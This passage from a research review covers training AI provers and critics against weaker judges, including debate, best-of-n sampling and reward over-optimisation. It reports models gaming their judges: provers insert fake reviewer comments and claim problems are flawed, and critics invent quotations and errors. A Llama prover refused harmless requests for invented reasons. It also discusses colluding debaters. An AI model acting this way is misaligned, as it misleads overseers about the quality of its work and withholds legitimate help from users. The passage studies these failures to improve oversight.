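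The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rose at first with a lone agent's strength on five of the six sets, because a somewhat stronger agent revealed more informative squares. It then fell as the agent began to exploit the judge's errors, peaking between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. An experiment that compared only two levels of capability could therefore show that a stronger prover helps or harms the judge, depending on which levels it used.

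When only the adversary was strengthened, the agent named the right class slightly more often in most cases. The judge became less accurate, however, because more of what the judge saw had been chosen to undermine the agent's claim.

These results come from a judge trained only on randomly chosen squares. When the experimenters trained the judge on the squares that the agents revealed, and told it which class the agent had named, a lone agent did about as well as a debater. On ordinary handwritten digits, the judge was right 94.4% of the time with the lone agent and between 88.3% and 94.1% of the time with the various forms of debate. The opponent had mattered because the original judge was easy to exploit. Pictures are a special case because random squares usually point to the right class, while random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

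### From sampling to training

Arcadia Alignment regards success with best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for success with training. One objection is that drawing ten samples corresponds to a single step of training, and real training takes thousands. The group replies that selection moved the prover's win rate by more than 20 points, far more than one update would. It also cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy changes with win rate in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning goes further. If that holds for debate, best-of-n can show early that a judge can be exploited. When best-of-n produces no hacking, as with the critics on the programming problems, longer training still might, and a few of Arcadia Alignment's curves had begun to bend downwards.

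Sampling also treats each question separately, while a trained prover applies what it learns on one question to others. If claiming to have tested the code slightly raises the judge's score on every question, for example, a trained prover could start making that claim in all its answers.

Sampling may exaggerate the danger in another respect. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper pointed out that a consultant who submits whichever argument the judge scores highest behaves as if it had a perfect model of the judge. A trained model has to predict what the judge will accept, and because its predictions are imperfect, honesty might be the safer strategy. The commenter suggested rewarding a consultant for being convincing and, very slightly, for being wrong, to test whether honesty wins for reasons other than luck.

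Debaters that have not trained for the game may also be unusually bad at lying. Kenton and colleagues note that their models had already been tuned to be honest, which could handicap whichever side had to defend a wrong answer. Training to win would reward a model for overcoming that handicap. It might also teach the honest side to make better use of its turns, so the finding that rebuttals add nothing may not hold for trained debaters. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its sampling results with full training runs.

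## Training one model against a weaker model judge

A prover trained on a judge's approval, with no opponent, often improves for a while and then gets worse even as the judge's scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score, which counted as true quality, peaked and then fell.

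Two formulas describe the gain in true quality, *R*:

best-of-n sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The distance *d* is how far optimisation has moved the model's outputs from where they started. It is calculated as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant *α* reflects the early gains, and *β* reflects how quickly exploitation of the judge erodes them. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, quality peaks at a distance of 2, or about 150 samples, and the whole gain has vanished at a distance of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted their results with up to 60,000.

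The fall points to judge errors that grow as the model moves towards outputs the judge scores highly. Simple random errors would not explain it. If each score were true quality plus well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would still raise quality, though more slowly than it raised the scores.

Gao and colleagues compared provers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the judge more. It started out better and improved less, but both provers peaked in quality at almost the same distance from their initial policies, and the gap between the judge's score and true quality was nearly the same. They tried only two sizes, both small by current standards. The judge's size had a clearer effect, with larger reward models producing better provers.

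Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

### Self-play on school mathematics

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model trained on its own judgments, using direct preference training. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems. The same model then judged each answer without an answer key, and training favoured the answers it accepted. On new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it accepted more than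 90% of the wrong ones after training.

The judge was as capable as the prover, so the experiment tests training a prover for a judge's approval without an opponent, but not training one that is more capable than its judge. The prover's accuracy was low partly because Zhou had it answer without its usual reasoning. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it could work through them. Rewarding correct answers directly did not raise accuracy either, so two short rounds of training were probably too little to teach the prover much under any reward. The results are strong evidence that training made the judge less reliable, but weak evidence about how much a prover can learn from such a judge.

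The wrong answers also fooled models not used in the training. A Qwen3 judge 3.5 times the prover's size accepted 77% of them. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, let through 55% in its best run. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 47%. When Zhou made the panel's approval the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. This is evidence against the hope that a more varied panel will be much harder to exploit.

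When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both prover and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

Zhou also varied the size of the Qwen3 model. The last column below is a minimum, calculated by assuming that the judge accepted every correct answer.

| Parameters of prover and judge | Prover accuracy, before → after | Judge's pass rate after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after (at least) |
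|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18% → 16% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| 4 billion | 31% → 30% | 91% | 65% | 87% |
| 8 billion | 32% → 33% | 95% | 44% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 42% → 39% | 92% | 61% | 87% |

The larger models were more accurate, but none had a reliable judge after training. Because the prover and the judge increased in size together, these figures do not show the effect of a stronger prover alone.

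### Which tasks are exposed

Zhou gives an upper bound on how far the judge's pass rate can exceed the prover's accuracy:

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the prover's accuracy cannot exceed the prover's error rate, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. In the experiment, the prover was right 20% of the time, so the gap could be at most 80 percentage points, and training brought it to 74. The gap can be largest on tasks near the edge of the prover's ability, where most of its answers are wrong.

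On any given task, such a gap cannot be as large when the prover is more accurate. But a small gap does not mean the judge catches the remaining wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the prover's answer, and to reject when unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Under a stricter rule, the judge had to write down its own answer before using the prover's, and the prover's answer passed only if the two matched. This cut the false positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the prover's answer throughout.

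Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake. If the judge answers independently, its false positive rate cannot exceed the rate at which its own answers are wrong, about 7% here. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers was therefore not solving the problems independently, even though it was able to and had been instructed to.

Zhou then used a version of this judge that never saw the prover's answer to provide the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. A similar reward also prevented the problem with the Gemma prover. In that experiment, however, the judge that solved problems first may have owed some of its advantage to longer reasoning, since it could use up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256.

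Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge is too weak. On 120 programming problems, Zhou used best-of-16 sampling with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the same model as judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from 59 points to 64 under this requirement, and the judge's own solution was usually wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the requirement reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

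Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in 12 rounds that each built on the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored highly but failed a set of hidden tests:

| Task | Ordinary judge (two runs) | Judge answers first (two runs) |
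|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges of numbers that overlap or touch | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading lengths of time written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the faulty programs also merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason to give full marks. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly written input, and in one run the programs ended up with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

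Only 4 of 96 programs fooled the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 when it judged the first task in the ordinary way. Haiku had solved that task in all three attempts, while Opus had solved it in one of three. Ability on the specific task seems to have mattered more than general capability. Opus's success when it answered first may also have been partly luck, since it depended on writing a correct solution, which Opus often failed to do.

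Gozel used only four small tasks, and the effect could not appear in two of them. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The same study audited the default settings of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate's, and nine used the weaker instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view.

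### Checking and judging plausibility

To check an answer, a judge needs evidence besides the answer itself, such as its own solution or a test it can run. Otherwise it can only assess whether the answer looks right. Zhou's results show that even a judge that can solve the task may not check the answer unless the protocol forces it to. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge likewise stopped checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

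A judge that answers first accepts a correct answer only if it has found that answer too, which limits its ability to supervise a better prover. If a prover solves 80% of problems and the judge solves 60%, the judge must reject at least a quarter of the prover's correct answers, all on problems that the judge got wrong. The prover could still surpass the judge if what it learns on easier problems carries over to harder ones, but the reward cannot directly train it to solve problems that are beyond the judge. The rule also requires answers that can be compared, so it suits numerical answers better than essays.

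### Judges that reason about open-ended work

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning helps a judge when there is no single answer to match. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored responses to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three provers with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

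With the non-reasoning judges, most provers eventually received the maximum score from the judge they trained on, but their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising.

When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that a Llama prover with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked. Across more than 100 outputs, it refused harmless requests for invented reasons and added text vouching for its own response. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding these responses after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

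The small Llama prover had learned to fool two much stronger judges. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by the second, GPT-4.1, it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The other two provers did not do as well there, so the effect may depend on the starting model.

A high gold-standard score therefore could not show that quality had improved, because the gold-standard judge's scores also depended on how the response looked. The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' curves, because they used a model's score to measure true quality.

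Testing the judges on fixed examples did little to predict the results of training provers against them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet of these two, only the non-reasoning judge produced provers whose gold-standard scores fell. A reasoning judge that had not learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning scored 85.1, and its provers' gold-standard scores also fell. One likely explanation is that the 4-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from that reasoning, also learned its errors, so arguments that exploited those errors scored well with both judges.

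### People who see the answer first

People reviewing AI work usually see the proposed answer before forming their own, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. Being able to do the task does not fully protect them from being misled by a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

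Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people to rate defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system. In the case where the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

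The benefit mostly disappeared once the first group saw the advice and could revise their verdicts. Their accuracy dropped to 43.2%, not reliably different from the 34.2% accuracy of people who saw the advice at the start and had to confirm or change it. Few people in either group adopted the wrong verdict outright, and most of those who got the case wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a second experiment with 260 people, the share who were right on all three misleading cases was again almost the same in the two groups, at 31.3% and 29.5%.

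Zhou's judge could not be persuaded to change its answer this way, because the matching rule decided the verdict. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for people, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else resolves any disagreement.

Professionals may hold on to their first answers more firmly. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis rarely changed it after seeing the AI's view, and they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that make people think for themselves reduced overreliance more than explanations did, especially among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

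More detailed advice may simply be more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Changing how its advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

When the AI is usually right, people who answer before seeing its opinion can do worse overall. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. None of these experiments used an AI trained to win its reviewers' approval. Such training would make the AI's mistakes harder to spot and following it more dangerous.

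## Training debaters against a weaker model judge

When a prover trains alone, no opponent challenges it if it learns to mislead the judge. Debate training adds a critic that is rewarded when the judge rejects the prover's answer. This reward encourages the critic to expose false claims, but also to invent flaws. Since 2023, researchers have tested the effects of these incentives, first with stories hidden from the judge and then with mathematics problems the judge could read in full.

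### Early experiments with hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. For each question, the same model wrote an argument for each of two possible answers. Neither argument could respond to the other, because earlier models had struggled to engage with their opponents. The winning side received a reward based on how strongly the judge preferred it, and the losing side received a matching penalty.

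The debaters became more persuasive. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers, and over 50 training steps its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about evaluating arguments. When the debaters were equally matched, their strength had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge. When one debater was stronger, accuracy depended heavily on whether that debater was defending the right answer.

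*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from training the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model imitate earlier debates about stories hidden from the judge. The model then wrote two versions of each speech for the same side, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human verdicts and then kept fixed. Before tuning, it had sided with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

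The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other saved versions, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Consultancy training also made the model more persuasive. The judge accepted 50% of its answers, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not clearly change.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. Debaters that did well with the tuned judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the tuned judge.

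Most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. Across all stages of training, accuracy was 68% with one consultant and 77% with debate. It was 75% when the judge read two consultants together, each defending a different answer without seeing the other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after one round, in which nobody could reply, as after two. As in earlier work with hidden stories, better evidence seems to have mattered more than refutation.

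### A more accurate prover and a less accurate judge

Both of these experiments assigned the answers, so they could not show whether training made a prover right more often. In a 2026 experiment, Wells and others let the prover choose its own answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The prover wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. In a longer version, the prover replied and the critic spoke again. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

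With this judge, debate training made the prover more accurate than training it alone for the judge's approval, though less accurate than training it on the answer key. In the longer debates, the prover's accuracy kept rising, but the judge's dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by agreeing with the prover, then attacked the solution in its last turn, when the prover could no longer answer.

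These two trends can occur together because reinforcement learning compares a prover's attempts with each other. Wells and others had the prover attempt each problem eight times and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward. If a critic lowers the reward for every attempt, the average falls too, and correct attempts can still score above it.

In an invented example, half of the prover's attempts are correct. An attempt earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens as the critic becomes more forceful:

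| Critic | Correct attempts accepted | Incorrect attempts accepted | Average reward | Average for correct attempts, minus overall average | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | +0.30 | 80% |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | +0.10 | 60% |
| Overwhelming | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 50% |

With the harsh critic, correct attempts still earn three times as much reward as incorrect ones, but the prover learns more slowly. The advantage of being correct is a third as large as before, while the verdicts vary just as much by chance, so detecting it equally reliably would take about nine times as many attempts. With the overwhelming critic, correctness doesn't affect the reward, so the prover has nothing to learn from.

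The judge looks even worse as the prover improves, because it rejects more good solutions. If 80% of attempts are correct, the judge is right 86% of the time with the mild critic and 42% of the time with the harsh one.

This experiment provides limited evidence because Wells and others ran each protocol only once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the prover that trained alone. Debate had no visible advantage when the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, which left little for a critic to add, but it gradually rejected more correct solutions as the critic trained.

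### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment in August 2026. The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, served as both prover and critic, with different instructions for each role. In both roles it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The researchers set half of the problems aside for testing.

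In the main version of the game, the prover wrote a solution, the critic wrote one reply and the judge ruled on the final answer. The two players split a reward of 1 according to the judge's eight votes, apart from penalties for breaking the format or length rules. The researchers compared this game with training the prover alone under the same judge and with training it on the answer key.

Without a critic, the prover's reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily as it accepted more wrong answers. With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the prover's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on the test problems were as follows:

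| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding a critic raised the peak by 2.1 points, and replacing the judge with the answer key raised it by 4.7, so debate recovered 45% of the performance gap.

The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without a critic. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. If those attempts were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent ones, the probability would be about 93%. The 45% figure is even less certain because its ceiling comes from one run.

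The comparison of how long each method stayed near its peak is not entirely even. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. After the same number of steps, a debating prover had therefore probably changed less than one that trained alone. Gao and colleagues found that provers exploit a judge more as they move further from their starting point, so slower training may explain some of the judge's stability, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

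### How the players influenced the judge

Debaters can hack a judge with anything that affects the verdict but has no bearing on whether the answer is right, such as length, confidence, emphasis or a claim of authority. Carro and colleagues describe debate as a promising way to train models but call preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

Kenton and colleagues found that both provers and critics learned to sway the judge. The prover that trained alone began to add comments written as if by a judge or critic who had already reviewed its solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became superficial, even though its weights never changed.

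In debate, the prover still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem, but it did not develop the same impersonation habit. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the prover had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won it a few votes but seldom a majority.

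Instructions had little lasting effect on the critic. One critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions, and another to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both behaved the same way, because both received more reward when the prover lost. Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic, whose part they discard after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must argue a case whatever the truth.

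Persuasive tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the answer key determined the reward, the prover got far more reward on its training problems than on new ones. When the judge determined the reward, the gap was much smaller. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a lot with the answer key but only a little with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a prover can exploit a flaw in the judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some. If so, the prover could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

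Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, but the prover learned to exploit this judge faster than one that scored solutions one at a time. In the other, the prover had to break its solution into short numbered steps. The prover's accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Limits on the critic

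The main results depend on capping the length of the critic's visible text. In preliminary runs without a cap, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that the prover's accuracy then collapsed. The critic in these runs resembles the overwhelming critic in the invented example, whose attacks leave the prover no reward for being right.

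The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but the prover's accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, while the prover has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this, since it forces the prover to write a very convincing solution. But the word limit stops the critic from explaining a subtle flaw at length. A hundred words may be enough to point out a mistake in a contest problem but may be too few for a program with thousands of lines, where an error can depend on how several distant parts interact.

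The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs to be trained at all. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the prover. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found that with best-of-n sampling, an ordinary critic helped and a stronger one added little. The results may differ because full training gives the prover time to learn a fixed critic's blind spots and sampling does not. Google DeepMind's fixed critics were also different models from the prover, and may have been poor at the task.

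### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and could give only short replies, to see whether debate helps more when the judge is less capable. The prover that trained alone learned to exploit this judge much sooner than the original one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the prover answer the critic slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on prover accuracy.

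With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge produced a prover nearly as accurate as the one trained against the standard judge with a single critique. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's. The researchers suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how accurate it is at the start, although a less accurate judge slows the prover's learning. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep that judge reliable.

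The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem, often in bold type or capital letters. The prover's rebuttal also used capitals and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when both sides were present. The opposing claims may have prompted it to check the solution, or the two players' tricks may have partly cancelled out.

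### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would override instructions to deceive. They told the prover to give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, using unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Late in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. With or without a critic, its peak accuracy was similar to that of a prover given ordinary instructions.

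The researchers explain that giving a right answer was an easier way to win than defending a wrong one. This is slight evidence for the hope behind debate, but the effect occurred even without an opponent. Against the weakened judge, the prover that trained alone learned to ignore the instruction over about the first fifth of training. It then began to hack the judge, as the prover with ordinary instructions had.

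In another run with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to cause the wrong verdict. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge accepted. The judge's MCC was lower, but the prover became about as accurate, compared with a run using an ordinary critic. As in the experiment by Wells and others, the prover could learn from a judge whose verdicts had become less reliable.

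An instruction to deceive is a mild form of misalignment, because a model can drop it as soon as something else earns more reward. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal through training might hold on to it more firmly. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives accurate rewards only if both sides try to win, and that two models that already shared a goal could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore recommend starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do that.

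### Why the two teams got different results

The two mathematics experiments agree that a prover can become more accurate under a weaker judge. They disagree about whether the judge stays reliable. Their designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Wells and others | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
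| Problems | Harder questions from the public MATH collection | Private set of harder contest problems |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No such cap |
| Critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge during training | Rejected more correct solutions | MCC stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to saturation. In their view, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most wrong solutions, so Wells and others had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The Google DeepMind model still had to learn how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also cite as reasons that their models were more capable and that they trained all of the model's weights. If a critic has little left to learn about finding errors, persuasion may be its main way to win more often. That would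 explain why saturation leads to hacking, although neither team tested it directly.

Wells and others blamed the rules of the game. Their critic always gained from a rejection, had no reward for honesty and spoke last. They expected the same behaviour with other models and tasks. They suggested penalising critiques that the prover can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

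The preliminary runs at Google DeepMind support this second explanation. They used harder problems and more capable models, and the critic still dominated without a length limit. At a typical rate of three words to four tokens, 768 tokens is about 575 words, nearly four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed in their main runs. The word limit may therefore account for much of the difference between the two results, though saturation could still affect how soon the problem appears. Separating the two effects would require training on the same problems with short and long critiques, then repeating the comparison on an easier set.

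The choice of judge may also matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was about as good as the prover at the start of training, and it reasoned through each exchange. When Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning, the critic bluffed more often and the judge was easily swayed. A judge as small as Llama 3.1 8B may have been easy to sway from the start.

### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

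A critic rewarded for every rejection will attack correct solutions too. One alternative is to reward it for accurate verdicts, which Kenton and colleagues tried with a fixed prover and the answer key. In one version, the critic only had to say whether the solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it also improved, but slowly.

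The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too anchored to its initial judgement. Either problem would limit how well debate can work, because a better critic helps little if the judge doesn't respond to good criticism. Either one might also explain why the critic's reward in the main experiment levelled off early.

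The task was also harder because the judge ruled only on the final answer. Even after the critic had exposed a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary for a weak judge.

Some researchers train models without a judge who could be misled. In *SPIRAL* (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, models learn to reason by playing competitive games against each other, and the rules determine the winner. Such training can produce a more capable prover, but it leaves open how to reward work that no fixed rule can score.

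### Attempts to train prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator assigns each of the prover's subclaims a probability of being true instead of attacking one of them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they call the first full attempt to train models with this method. The models debated questions about long stories, and each debate ended with a stronger model, such as GPT-5 mini, deciding whether the last subclaim was correct.

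Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so the prover learns against an opponent that has already adapted to its current strategy. Guan and Hou followed this advice by training the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth round. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, and the prover for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

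Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

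Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward the right strategy without giving models a practical way to learn it. Poor subclaims make the final checks unreliable, so the estimator learns the wrong things, and its poor estimates give the prover little to learn from. Guan and Hou consider this a structural problem and not just a result of using small models.

Guan and Hou's experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation. Training in the main set-up ran for up to 100 rounds, so the prover received at most 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds. The debates were also shallow, and the experiment did not test arguments with the deliberately hidden flaws that the protocol was designed to handle. Since the prover hardly changed, the results provide little evidence of how well the estimator would work with a more capable prover.

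They propose training in stages. The first stage would use subclaims that a program can check exactly, to make sure the reward is reliable. The estimator would then learn to give accurate probabilities on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims, and the prover would start adapting to the estimator only after that.

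## Checking AI-written proofs and code in practice

Guan and Hou's proposed training would begin with claims that a program can check exactly. Mathematicians already use such programs to check some of the hardest work that AI models produce, while software companies rely on a mix of people, tests and other models. These cases show how real checkers handle work from capable provers, but they cannot show how much the prover's capability affected judge accuracy, because nobody gave the same checkers comparable work from a weaker model.

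### What a proof assistant leaves for people to check

The proof assistant Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck their work by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results. It rejects a proof with even one invalid step, regardless of the proof's style or its author's reputation. Longer or more difficult proofs take more computing time, but the kernel applies the same rules to them.

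People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of code appear to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive integers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

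That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that made the statement true but much easier to prove would be worse. For example, if the condition on *n* accidentally excluded every number, the theorem would be true simply because it covered no cases, and the kernel would correctly accept a trivial proof.

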